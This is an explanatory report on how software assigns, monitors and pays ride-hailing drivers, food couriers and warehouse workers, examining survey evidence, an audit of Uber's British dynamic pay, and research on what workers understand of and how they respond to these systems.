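# What algorithmic management of workers shows about human awareness of, and resistance to, machine control

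## What is algorithmic management, and how does it direct drivers, couriers and warehouse workers?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly automate managers' tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work, setting pay, and disciplining and dismissing workers. Researchers first applied the term to platforms such as Uber, Deliveroo and DoorDash, which match workers with customers through an app. They now apply it to ordinary employers as well. According to *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, the practice is most common in finance, information and communications, and transport.

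Algorithmic management does not require AI. The software can be a simple program that assigns shifts by seniority or a machine-learning model that ranks thousands of drivers. Human managers can also be involved. In a warehouse, software typically produces a score and a human supervisor delivers the warning. In every case, a company buys or writes the software, chooses what it measures and can change the settings, so drivers who object to the app are disputing decisions that people at the company made.

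### Six mechanisms

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research from several disciplines and sorts employers' uses of algorithms into six mechanisms. It builds on the work of the economist Richard Edwards, who in 1979 described the workplace as contested terrain, where employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and workers resist. According to the review, algorithms give employers two new ways to do each of those three tasks.

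Employers direct workers by restricting what workers can see and do, and by recommending the choices that employers prefer. Food-delivery platforms, for example, limited what couriers could see of the available shifts and orders, so couriers chose without fully grasping what the app left out. Uber suggested that drivers rest when data on their braking and acceleration indicated erratic driving.

Evaluation works through recording and rating. Recording means continuously collecting data on what a worker does. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes, from the workers' side, how Amazon's warehouses do this with handheld devices and with barcodes on goods and workers' badges. Rating turns such data, or customers' opinions, into a measure of performance. In food delivery, complaints and satisfaction scores affect a courier's income, later orders and job security, according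 to research reviewed in *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026).

Employers discipline workers by replacing and rewarding them. Replacing means removing a worker who falls short and giving the work to someone else. Platforms do this through deactivation, which means closing the worker's account. Rewarding means giving more money or better opportunities to workers who behave as the employer wishes. Delivery platforms often do this with game-like elements, such as a bonus for completing a set number of deliveries by Sunday night. *OpenCourier* (2025), a proposal for community-owned delivery platforms, warns that such incentives can conflict with workers' other interests.

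Employers used machines and rule books to control work long before algorithms, with assembly lines that set the pace and staff manuals that set penalties. Kellogg and colleagues list four ways in which algorithms go further. They can draw on far more data, give feedback at once, adjust to what people do, and remain opaque to the people they govern. The opacity has three causes. Companies keep their formulas secret, most workers lack the technical training to read them, and even computer scientists cannot fully understand some machine-learning models. Publishing the formulas would remove only the first cause.

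This framework assumes that workers will resist control, but we need evidence to tell whether they do and whether they gain anything by it. Edwards's theory treats resistance as inevitable, and Kellogg and colleagues extend that view to algorithms, using the word "algoactivism" for workers' attempts to evade, exploit or contest the systems.

### A ride

Once a driver opens the app, the phone reports its position. When a passenger requests a ride, the platform's software compares nearby drivers and offers the job to one of them, who has a few seconds to accept. The platform tracks each worker's acceptance rate, which is the share of offered jobs the worker accepts.

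Kellogg and colleagues cite a 2016 study which found that Uber drivers could not see a passenger's destination before accepting a trip, so they could hardly judge whether it would be profitable. Uber has since added the destination and fare to its offers in many places. Uber and Lyft also began sending drivers the next ride before the current one ended. Drivers could pause this queue, but it restarted once they logged back in and accepted another ride.

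The passenger pays a fare, which may include surge pricing, a temporary price rise when customers outnumber available drivers. Part of the fare goes to the driver, and the platform keeps the rest. The platform's share of the fare is called the take rate. Drivers used to earn a fixed rate per mile and minute, so they could check their pay with simple arithmetic. Under dynamic pay, an undisclosed formula sets the pay for each job separately. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing over time, focuses on this practice.

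After the trip, the passenger rates the driver out of five stars. Drivers risk deactivation if their average falls below the platform's local minimum, if a passenger accuses them of dangerous driving, or if the software flags their account for fraud. All of this can happen without the driver talking to anyone at the company.

Algorithmic management can also protect drivers. An interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, said that some platforms automatically log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue. The company still sets the limit, and a driver who needs one more fare to cover the day's fuel has no one to ask for an exception.

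### A food delivery

For food delivery, the dispatch software has to estimate when the food will be ready, as well as how long a courier needs to reach the restaurant and how long the trip to the customer will take. It then offers the order to a courier, sometimes with a second order roughly on the way. The customer gets an estimated arrival time and a map showing the courier's location.

Those estimates also shape how customers judge the courier. A customer who sees the courier's dot stand still for eight minutes may think the courier is lazy, when the kitchen is slow or the app has added a second order. The courier often cannot explain the delay either. *When Data Becomes Judgment* attributes this friction to the design of the platforms' information systems, which do not give workers the wider context of an order and leave them to deal with the customer's annoyance. The customer's rating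 can then affect the courier's future work.

Many platforms also divide a city into zones. A courier logs in to one zone or books a shift there, and the platform can close the zone to more couriers once it has enough. This is an example of what Kellogg and colleagues call restriction, and it lets the platform decide, before the first order arrives, who may work.

Couriers can usually reject an order. On some platforms this has no consequences, while on others they lose priority for better orders or earlier access to shifts. Couriers may also be unable to tell whether they have been penalized. If a courier rejects a poorly paid order and then waits twenty minutes for the next one, the wait could be a penalty or just the result of a quiet evening. *OpenCourier* describes such workers as having little influence over which tasks they get, what they earn and where they can appeal, while the platform's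 operators can control all of these.

### A warehouse shift

Warehouse workers have a workplace and a supervisor, and are often employees. A shift starts with a badge scan, after which a device gives the worker the location of the first item. Workers depend on the device because Amazon's storage software assigns goods to whatever shelf has room. Kellogg and colleagues point out that workers cannot work out for themselves where an item is, and that they had no way to find anything when the software broke down.

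When a worker scans an item, the software records where the goods are and adds one timestamped unit to the worker's count.

That count feeds into the rate, the number of items a worker must process per hour. Suppose the rate is 120, or one item every 30 seconds. If the system records nothing for ten minutes of the hour, the worker must process all 120 items in the other 50 minutes to keep up. That is a pace of 144 an hour, or one item every 25 seconds. With twenty unrecorded minutes, the required pace would be 180 an hour.

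How much a worker must speed up after a pause depends heavily on the period over which the company averages the rate. Over a ten-hour shift the target is 1,200 items, and a worker who loses ten minutes has 590 left to reach it, which requires about 122 items an hour. A short pause is therefore much harder to make up when the company checks every hour than when it checks every shift, though in both cases the company can accurately state the rate as 120 an hour.

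The unrecorded minutes may also count against the worker separately as time off task, which is time when a warehouse system records no work from them. The worker may still be working then, because a search for a missing item leaves the same gap in the record as a toilet visit, a chat or a jammed conveyor. Cheon and Erickson, who spent two years on ethnographic research among Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of them, describe discrepancies between the labour the system tracked and the labour workers put in, which people had to sort out. Sixteen interviews can show that such mismatches occur and how workers live with them, but not how often they happen.

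Earlier warehouse studies, which Cheon and Erickson review, found that software scores the workers and human managers use the scores as grounds for sanctions or dismissal. If a worker fell behind because the conveyor jammed, the manager may accept the explanation and correct the record, or may issue the warning anyway. An Uber driver with a falling rating often has no manager to persuade. But the warehouse manager works for the company that set the rate, and can cite the score to justify the warning.

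### How common are such systems?

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Interviewers asked about 15 kinds of tool, including software that allocates schedules, tracks location or penalises poor work. A firm with even one of these tools counted as a user of algorithmic management.

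The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that, on that measure, 90 per cent of American firms use algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. The extent of use differs even more. Over three quarters of the American managers said that their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, while most Japanese firms that used any had only one type. In the European countries, 69 per cent of firms had tools to instruct workers and 35 per cent had tools to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of firms had software to reward good performance and 14 per cent had software to punish poor performance.

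The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes simply collecting data on workers. A firm whose only such tool is an electronic time clock would be counted in the 90 per cent along with Amazon. The survey is good evidence of how many firms have these tools and, because managers in every country answered the same questions, of how countries compare. It cannot measure what share of workers the tools affect or how much weight managers give to the output.

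On 14 October 2026, the European Commission published a newer poll, a Flash Eurobarometer of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies (those somewhat above medium size). EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives the main result in its title, but the 42 per cent covers AI and algorithmic management together, so it would include a firm whose only AI is a chatbot for customers.

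About 15 per cent of the firms in the poll use such tools to monitor performance and productivity. Only 42 per cent of the firms use the technology at all, and the Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of those use it for monitoring. EUbusiness gives 36 per cent as the share of all companies interviewed, but that cannot be right, because both outlets put use for customer service at 47 per cent, which is more than the share of all firms that use the technology for any purpose.

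In the same poll, 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and companies described only 2 per cent of decisions as fully automated. Employers reported these figures themselves, and the bar for a human decision is low, since a supervisor who approves a ranked list in ten seconds has formally taken one. The sample also doesn't represent the best-known cases, Uber and Amazon, which are far too large to be in it.

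Surveys of workers produce much smaller numbers. Eurofound found that 19 per cent of EU employees say a computer program monitors their performance, 18 per cent say one allocates their tasks and 10 per cent say one determines their working hours. The underlying survey consisted of over 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 European countries in 2024, and also supplied the data for Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026).

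The Commission's research centre surveyed 70,316 people across the EU by telephone in late 2024 and early 2025. The resulting report, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), found that 24 per cent of workers have their working time allocated automatically, more than double Eurofound's figure for working hours. Workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, so the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions and from who answered them.

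The gap between 79 per cent of firms and 19 per cent of employees arises at least partly because a firm that uses one tool in one department counts in full towards the firms' figure, while most of its staff can truthfully answer no. Workers also cannot report a program they have not noticed, which is a reason to read their figures as a minimum.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues estimate that only about 2 per cent of EU workers face every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management in their classification. They estimate that about another 7 per cent have their location tracked digitally and their work directed by software, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics. Ride-hailing, delivery and Amazon's warehouses are extreme cases, and researchers chose to study them partly for that reason.

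### What the evidence has to keep apart

These cases matter beyond work because of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. Drivers, couriers and warehouse workers have already faced a small version of this loss of control, so their experience offers some evidence about whether people would notice it and coordinate against it. The evidence is only partial because companies own and tune the systems that manage these workers, so a worker who resists the software is resisting other people.

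The sentence "workers resist the algorithm" can refer to several different things, and the studies in this field measure different ones. Five need separate treatment:

- Knowing that a system decides: a courier realises that software, with no human dispatcher involved, chose who got the order.
- Knowing how it decides: the courier can say what raises or lowers the chance of the next order, and is right about it.
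- Minding it: the courier finds the arrangement unfair, stressful or degrading.
- Acting against it: the courier rejects orders to force up the price, complains, strikes or sues.
- Changing the outcome: couriers end up with better pay, safer work or more secure accounts.

Any of these can occur without the others. Warehouse workers may know exactly what rate they must meet, hate it, and comply because they need the pay. A driver may understand that software sets the fare and be content with that as long as the fare is good. Drivers can also act energetically on a mistaken theory of how the algorithm works. An interview study that records workers' tricks shows that they act, but finding out whether the tricks affect earnings requires earnings data.

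The last item on the list also needs a standard, especially for laws and agreements meant to protect workers. A protection has worked if workers have a better outcome, measured against a comparison, after the company has adjusted to it. Suppose couriers in a city earn 5 dollars per delivery and make four deliveries an hour, or 20 dollars an hour. The city orders the platform to pay 6 dollars per delivery. The platform adds a fee to each order, customers order less, and couriers now make three deliveries an hour. Their hourly pay has fallen to 18 dollars even though their pay per delivery has risen by a fifth.

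The rule may have helped couriers even though those numbers make it look like a failure. Suppose that hourly pay in a similar city nearby, without the rule, fell from 20 dollars to 16 over the same months because demand was weak everywhere. If pay in the two cities would otherwise have moved together, the rule left couriers about 2 dollars an hour better off than they would have been. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the platform may also have responded by admitting fewer couriers. Those it shut out earn nothing from the platform, and average hourly pay among those still working leaves them out.

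## How much do workers know about how the system treats them?

Drivers and couriers generally know that software assigns and scores their work. They know much less about the rules it follows, and have had to infer them from experience, from one another and, more recently, from the records that companies hold on them. Their theories are often partly right. In 2023, Uber also stopped showing its British drivers some information they used to see.

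### What drivers worked out on forums

In *Working with Machines* (2015), one of the first studies of the subject, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities, along with 12 passengers, and read 128 posts from drivers' online forums. The companies told drivers little beyond the general rule that the closest driver gets the request. Drivers could see that the rule had exceptions, because the app sometimes sent them to a distant passenger when they knew other drivers were nearer.

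Nobody explained these exceptions, so drivers came up with their own explanations. One driver got a request from over ten minutes away but knew that three others were waiting near the passenger. The driver concluded that the system had made a GPS error and let the job go. Another drove 17 miles to a pickup without resentment, assuming that few drivers were out. A third had learned that Lyft searched a wider area the longer a driver waited, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Drivers who did not know this thought the distant requests were errors, or believed that drivers with better ratings got priority. Lee and colleagues treat the third driver's account as correct, though the companies would not disclose the details that could confirm it.

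The forums were most useful when drivers could test the advice. A new driver with a rating of 4.63 who asked how to raise it received about 50 comments within two hours, and people who asked such questions often reported later that the tips had worked. Questions about job assignment and surge pricing mostly drew sympathy and jokes. Nobody on the forum knew more than the companies had announced, so they couldn't explain why a driver had to cross the whole city for a passenger.

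Drivers could be wrong even about their ratings. Many thought passengers rated them the way people rate films or restaurants, where a perfect score is rare. Most of the twelve passengers in the study said they were more lenient with drivers than with products. That sample is too small to settle the question, and people may describe themselves as kinder than they are. But the drivers had no way to check, because the app showed them an average without the reasons behind it.

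Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, followed five forums for Uber drivers for nine months and interviewed seven drivers. Drivers constantly discussed surge pricing. They had noticed that the surge depends on where the passenger is, so a driver inside a high-priced zone could still get a request from a cheaper one next to it, and that the surge tended to vanish once many of them had driven there. The standard advice to newcomers was "Don't chase the surge".

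Drivers found it harder to judge Uber's messages about demand. The company described measured and expected demand in much the same language, so a driver deciding whether to go out could not tell which it meant. One driver asked why Uber had promised the biggest night of the year when everything was dead. A support representative replied that the forecast was based on data from previous years and would never be completely accurate.

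Some drivers were also unsure whether a person or a program was answering their complaints. They suspected that software wrote the first replies by picking out keywords, and they called the support staff "Uber's robots". Uber did use human representatives, some of them in the Philippines, but they sent template answers and could not negotiate. The difference may therefore not have mattered much to a driver with a complaint.

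Rosenblat and Stark warn that drivers who join forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. More seriously, researchers could seldom compare a driver's theory with the company's rules. Dasgupta (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, objects that research on platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo has relied mainly on workers' experiences and anecdotes. These are good evidence of what workers believe, but to check whether those beliefs are right, researchers need either the rules themselves or data on a great many jobs.

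### What couriers believe, and what it makes them do

Heiland (2022), in *Die soziale Konstruktion von Algorithmen*, argues that food couriers build mental models of the dispatch software, meaning working assumptions about what it rewards and punishes, and adapt their behavior to them. These models match the real system only to a limited extent, but they still guide couriers' decisions and so help determine what the software achieves.

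Suppose a courier wrongly believes that rejecting two orders in a row leads to a long wait for the next one. The courier will accept badly paid orders to avoid the wait, and the platform will get the high acceptance rate that a penalty would have produced, without having imposed one. Heiland calls this obedience in advance, and argues in *Black Box Power* (2022) that opacity contributes decisively to the effectiveness of algorithmic management, because workers who do not know the rules monitor themselves.

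A British Uber driver quoted in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* said that a driver who turns down two jobs and then gets no more offers wonders, "Is the system trying to ignore me?", and takes the next job whether it suits or not. Uber benefits when drivers accept jobs out of this worry, whether or not it penalised the rejections, and it could remove the uncertainty by telling drivers what happens when they decline a job.

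In *The social construction of algorithms and the limits of algorithmic transparency*, Heiland and Sommer (2025) draw on a study of food-delivery work to argue that workers may keep acting on their own theories even when a system becomes transparent. This is easy to understand if the official explanation is general. A courier who reads that dispatch depends on distance, preparation time and the number of couriers available can explain almost any quiet evening by those factors, but can still explain it by the theory about rejected orders too.

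How much couriers can find out also varies between companies. *Predictability and transparency of working conditions for food delivery platform workers* (Leschke, 2024) found that the information workers get seems to depend more on decisions within each firm than on a country's welfare and labour-relations system. The delivery company Wolt pays a fee per task and a fee for distance. AlgorithmWatch's *Wolt* compared the company's transparency report with the accounts of three couriers, who agreed that they could follow their earnings. One added that Wolt measured distance in a straight line, ignoring the layout of the streets. The couriers and the report disagreed mainly about the algorithm. Three couriers are too few to represent Wolt's workforce, but the pay structure shows that a platform can dispatch by software and still let couriers check their pay.

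Bonifacio (2021) observes that much of the research on algorithmic management shares the view that technology hides managers' control without removing it. Wolt's fee structure and Uber's silence about rejected jobs are both decisions made by these hidden managers.

Couriers can be right about how others see them and still be worse off for it. *When Data Becomes Judgment* interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese delivery platforms, which allowed a comparison of couriers' beliefs about customers with what customers said. The couriers believed customers watched the map and judged them by it. The customers confirmed they often took a stationary dot or an odd route as a sign of negligence.

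The couriers responded by taking less efficient routes that would look right on the customer's screen, a practice the researchers call "anticipatory data management". A courier might avoid a quicker road because it first leads away from the customer. The researchers do not claim that anyone designed the interface to have this effect. The study relies on interviews with 40 people, so it cannot measure how many minutes such detours add.

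### What Uber's British drivers could no longer see

Until 2023, Uber drivers in Britain could check the company's cut of every fare. Uber took a fixed share, 20 per cent at first and later 25 per cent, and drivers' weekly earnings reports listed what passengers had paid.

Uber announced dynamic pay in London in February 2023 and extended it nationwide by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, depending on the place, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' earnings reports. Some drivers got around this by asking passengers what they had paid, which Uber has since banned. One driver learned that his passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

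A few months after the change, 15 drivers discussed it at a workshop with Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford University. Many doubted that Uber was still taking only 25 per cent. They thought they were waiting longer between jobs and blamed a recruitment drive; one driver spoke of 10,000 newcomers. They also said they could no longer predict what a trip would pay.

Binns and colleagues could test much of this because British law entitles people to a copy of the personal data that organisations hold on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, had collected the data that 258 Uber drivers obtained under this law, covering over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files. No trip number connected a fare with a payment, so the researchers had to match the two by their timestamps. They could not do this for February 2022 to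 February 2023, because the field that normally held the passenger's fare contained something else during that period.

The audit reports hourly pay under two definitions of working time. Uber counts the time from accepting a job until the passenger gets out. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and ready for a job.

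| | Before dynamic pay | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay per hour, tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Real pay per hour, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Median take rate per driver | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per driver hour on trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it, adjusted for inflation. They do not deduct fuel, insurance or maintenance, which drivers pay for.

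Drivers were right that they were waiting longer. Dividing the tribunal's figure by Uber's gives the share of logged-in time that Uber counted as work, which was about 60 per cent before the change and 53 per cent after it. Pay for an hour of driving fell by only 3 per cent, while pay for an hour logged in fell by 14 per cent, so most of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Records from 258 drivers don't show how many others were on the road, so they can't establish whether new recruits caused the longer waits.

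The change in hourly pay also varied widely between drivers. Of the 114 drivers with monthly data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell by 8 per cent, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the whole sample's, but 8 per cent is smaller than the 14 per cent reported for the whole sample. They may have adjusted only the 14 per cent figure for inflation, in which case the real loss for these 114 drivers would be greater than 8 per cent.

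All 258 drivers had volunteered their data. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and those who sign up with an organisation that campaigns for gig workers may have had more trouble with the company than the rest. The 258 were also younger than private-hire drivers in London generally, with 58 per cent under 40 compared with 32 per cent in the regulator's statistics.

The study also had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old formula. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed in the same months, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pay on earnings or waiting times. They can be more confident about the variation in Uber's cut, because under the old system the cut was the same on every trip.

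### How drivers and Uber could both be right about the cut

Drivers said Uber was taking more than 25 per cent of the fare. An Uber spokesman said that the take rate had been stable for many years, and that cuts of nearly half the fare did not persist when averaged over a week. The audit supports part of each account.

Uber's mean take rate did stay at 25 per cent. But Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, making the take rate negative. These negative rates pulled the mean down, which helps explain how the median rose to 29 per cent while the mean did not change. Uber's average cut was above 25 per cent for 54 per cent of drivers.

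The cut was also larger on expensive trips. Where Uber's share was higher, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less per minute. A mean of percentages conceals this, because it gives a cheap trip the same weight as an expensive one. Three invented trips illustrate the effect:

| Passenger's fare | Take rate | Uber keeps | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10% | £1.00 | £9.00 |
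| £10 | 15% | £1.50 | £8.50 |
| £40 | 50% | £20.00 | £20.00 |

The mean of the three take rates is 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £22.50 of the £60 that passengers paid, or 37.5 per cent. Under the old fixed commission it would have kept £15. A driver who complains about the £40 trip and a company that reports a mean take rate of 25 per cent are both right.

Binns and colleagues calculated Uber's surplus, which they define as the revenue from an hour on trip minus the driver's pay, before the company's other costs. It was 38 per cent higher from March 2023 to October 2024 than from January 2020 to February 2022. Dynamic pay probably does not account for the whole increase. Uber's commission was still 20 per cent in 2020, and the later rise to 25 per cent would by itself have raised the surplus by about 10 per cent if drivers' hours and fares were much the same throughout the earlier period.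 The researchers also do not say that they adjusted the surplus for inflation, which was high in Britain in those years.

In December 2024 Uber began showing drivers a weekly average of its take rate. It calculates this average after subtracting passenger discounts and third-party fees, so the figure differs from the one in the audit. A weekly average also cannot show the pattern that drivers had complained about. The driver with the three invented trips would see either 25 or 37.5 per cent, depending on how Uber averages, and would still not know that half of the £40 had gone to the company.

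The drivers at the workshop were therefore right that Uber's cut could reach half the fare, which they had learned from a few awkward conversations with passengers. They could not tell from those conversations how common such trips were, or that Uber was losing money on others. A team of researchers needed 258 people's records to find that out.

### Does experience still help?

Drivers earn more if they can guess which jobs will come up where and how much each will pay. To see whether dynamic pay had made such knowledge obsolete, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict the pay for another year's. The models used more than 60 pieces of information about each trip, including its distance, duration and time of day. The researchers regarded the models as an upper limit on what an experienced driver could know.

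They scored the predictions using R². A score of 1 means every prediction is exactly right, 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means it does worse than that.

A model trained on data from 2021 predicted 2022 pay well, with a score of 0.84. A model trained on data from 2022 failed completely on 2023, with a score of −54. But one trained on data from 2023, when most trips already fell under dynamic pay, scored 0.89 on 2024. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' knowledge lost much of its value when the rules changed, and that drivers might gradually rebuild it if Uber left the new rules alone.

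The score of −54 is too bad to take at face value. It means that the model's squared errors were 55 times as large as those of someone who always guessed the average. Average pay for an hour of driving had changed by 3 per cent, so a driver relying on last year's experience would hardly have been so far out. Some older data also gave much better predictions than the 2022 data. Models trained on data from 2016 and 2017 scored 0.68 and 0.79 on trips in 2023, and one trained on data from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips in 2024. These results contradict the researchers' statement that data from before 2022 consistently predicted the later years poorly.

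A similar failure occurred before dynamic pay existed. The model trained on 2019 data scored −0.05 on trips from 2020. The pandemic doesn't seem to explain this, because the model trained on 2017 data scored 0.87 on the same trips. The cause may be something in the data for particular years. For example, the fare field had a different meaning for most of 2022. If the researchers included it among their 60 variables, the model for that year would have learned a relationship that no longer held in 2023.

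The test is thus better evidence that the new patterns can be learned than that the old ones had become useless. But the model learned from a great many drivers' trips, and a driver has only his or her own to learn from. Even a driver who could predict the pay for every trip exactly would not know the company's cut, because he or she would not know what the passenger had paid.

### Does Uber pay drivers differently for the same work?

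Under a fixed rate per mile and minute, two drivers who make the same trip at the same time earn the same. An undisclosed formula could pay them different amounts without either knowing. The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, based on data about their behaviour, demand and other factors. She has also compared work paid this way to gambling, because workers cannot tell in advance what their effort will earn.

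Uber denies that it bases a driver's pay on that driver's past behaviour. Critics point to what its chief executive told investors in February 2024. He described a move away from flat rates for time and distance, and spoke of "targeting of different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences and behaviour.

Those words allow both interpretations. If the software offers more airport runs to a driver who likes them, it is choosing trips by behaviour, while possibly paying everyone the same for each trip. If it offers a driver £11 for a trip that would get others £13, because that driver rarely refuses low offers, it is doing what Dubal describes. The chief executive also mentioned estimates for every trip "based on the driver", which sounds closer to the second practice, but a spoken remark on an investor call is weak evidence about a formula.

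Uber has openly varied the terms of work between drivers. Rosenblat and Stark found that in 2015 it offered some drivers a guaranteed minimum for each hour. To qualify, drivers typically had to accept 90 per cent of requests, complete a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. Uber did not disclose how it chose the drivers. Its support staff said only that certain guarantees went to a specific group, and that the company rotated them to be as fair as possible. Two drivers could earn different amounts for identical trips, though the guarantee was a bonus on top of a common rate and the drivers who were offered it knew its terms.

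In the audit of British drivers, the 93 who lost and the 21 who gained under dynamic pay had earned similar amounts per hour before it was introduced. Their pay then diverged, before converging somewhat towards the end of 2024. Neither hours worked nor years of experience explained the difference. The drivers who did as well as before or better tended to have somewhat higher acceptance rates.

That would fit a system that rewards obedient drivers, but it could also have a simpler explanation. A driver who accepts more jobs spends less time waiting and so earns more per logged-in hour, even if everyone gets the same price for the same trip. The two groups were also bound to differ afterwards, because the researchers sorted drivers by whether their pay had gone up or down. In any year, some drivers do better than the year before and others do worse. To find out whether 2023 was unusual, the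 researchers would have to sort drivers in the same way for two years under the old formula and measure how far the two groups diverged.

A proper test of Dubal's claim would compare what Uber offers drivers with different histories for the same trip at the same moment. Drivers can rarely arrange this, because the app normally offers a job to one driver at a time. Uber can run the comparison at any time, and could let independent researchers do so.

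## Do workers feel controlled by it?

Many drivers describe their work as freedom, even though they know that software assigns their rides and sets their pay and they have no way to find out how. Researchers disagree about why. Some argue that workers come to accept control when the job offers rewards they can try to win, as in a game, an idea much older than the apps. Others point out that drivers have compared the job with their alternatives and prefer it.

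### Making out

In the 1970s the sociologist Michael Burawoy worked for ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1982, first published in 1979), he asked why workers worked as hard as they did, whereas other industrial sociologists had mostly asked why they did not work harder.

The factory paid by the piece, with a bonus for output above a quota. Each operator had a personal target, which depended on the job, the machine and their experience. Some were satisfied with 125 per cent of the quota, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140, which everyone treated as the ceiling. They called reaching the target "making out". Minotakis (2026) explains in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* that this game involved the whole shop. Foremen helped operators to win, and operators competed for the easier machines and disciplined anyone who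 went over the ceiling.

Researchers now call such a contest a work game. The game relieved boredom and let operators make some decisions themselves. It also served the company, because operators trying to reach 140 per cent beat the quota and directed much of their irritation at each other. Burawoy argued that playing the game, more than the bonus, gave workers and managers a common interest.

In *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (Social Science Bites, 2016), Burawoy recalled asking his workmates why they were working so hard. They got furious, because they did not think they were. He attributed their view to clever management. But he was a doctoral student who, by his own account, ran the machines so badly that he endangered people. The work may simply have been harder for him than for them.

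He later worked in a Hungarian machine shop with similar machines. Unlike the Chicago operators, the Hungarians had no guaranteed minimum and were paid only by the piece, and he found that this insecurity made them work harder still. Drivers and couriers who are paid by the job, with no guaranteed minimum, are closer to the Hungarians. Their long hours are therefore weak evidence of consent, since they may just need the money.

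### A hundred interactions in a shift

Lindsey Cameron, a management researcher at the Wharton School, applied the idea of making out to ride-hailing. She interviewed 100 drivers, followed them over three years and drove for ride-hailing companies herself for two years. Cameron reports in *When Your Boss is a Computer Program* that drivers complied with the app's nudges or refused them, depending on which suited their interests. They turned down trips that were not worthwhile and so built up a fairly steady stream of work.

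Cameron told the magazine Knowledge at Wharton that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. She sees each interaction as producing consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance with the rules. Some drivers follow every suggestion, hoping to benefit. Others switch the app off and on, move to busier areas or decline several rides in a row. Both groups feel that they are choosing, and Cameron calls the choice small but "very real." Both also stay online, which is one of the company's main aims.

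She calls the result a "good bad job", one that people find attractive and meaningful even though its structure is bad for them. Most of the app-based workers she describes enjoy the work, or at least prefer it to their alternatives.

Her research is good evidence of how drivers use and talk about these choices, but weaker evidence that the choices make drivers content, because she had no comparison group with fewer choices. Drivers who like setting their own hours might be just as content if the app didn't let them decline rides.

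Minotakis raises a different objection, that couriers' consent is more precarious than the Chicago operators' was, especially during a dispute with management. The operators knew their rates and the standard they had to beat, whereas couriers face sudden changes in pay and compete with one another to work out rules that the company keeps secret. But uncertainty does not always stop people from playing. Casas Gonzalez (2025) observed workers at a German electronics manufacturer who tried very hard to meet unrealistic targets even though they felt far too unsure of the outcome, which contradicts part of Burawoy's account of why people make the effort.

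### Why Oslo's taxi drivers did not mind

Oppegaard (2026), in *Dependence and non-intervention*, studied drivers for taxi platforms in Oslo. Their algorithmic management was opaque, unpredictable and non-negotiable, yet the drivers stressed the flexibility they had and did not necessarily experience the system as control.

One explanation is that the drivers had other sources of income. Oslo has several platforms, as well as taxi work outside them, so no single company could decide whether a driver made a living. If one app cuts its pay, a driver can switch to another. This explanation attributes the drivers' freedom to their ability to leave an app, whereas Cameron attributes drivers' sense of choice to what they do while using it.

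The other reason is that the platforms control drivers through the market and do not intervene in the driving. *Platformization as subsumption* (Oppegaard, 2023), an earlier study based on interviews and Oppegaard's own work as a driver, described this control as covering the number of rides, the earnings and whether a driver can stay on the platform. A driver who stops for an hour's lunch gets no warning and loses only the fares, whereas a warehouse worker would accumulate an hour of time off task. The driver may lose as much money, but the loss feels like the ordinary cost of not working. A fall in pay can likewise feel like the result of a slow evening, even when the company has changed the pay formula.

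Oppegaard (2024), in *A step up?*, found that the drivers saw driving as one of very few job opportunities open to them in Norway, and as better than the others. They liked having comfortable surroundings, no supervisor and a chance of high earnings, but the long hours frustrated them.

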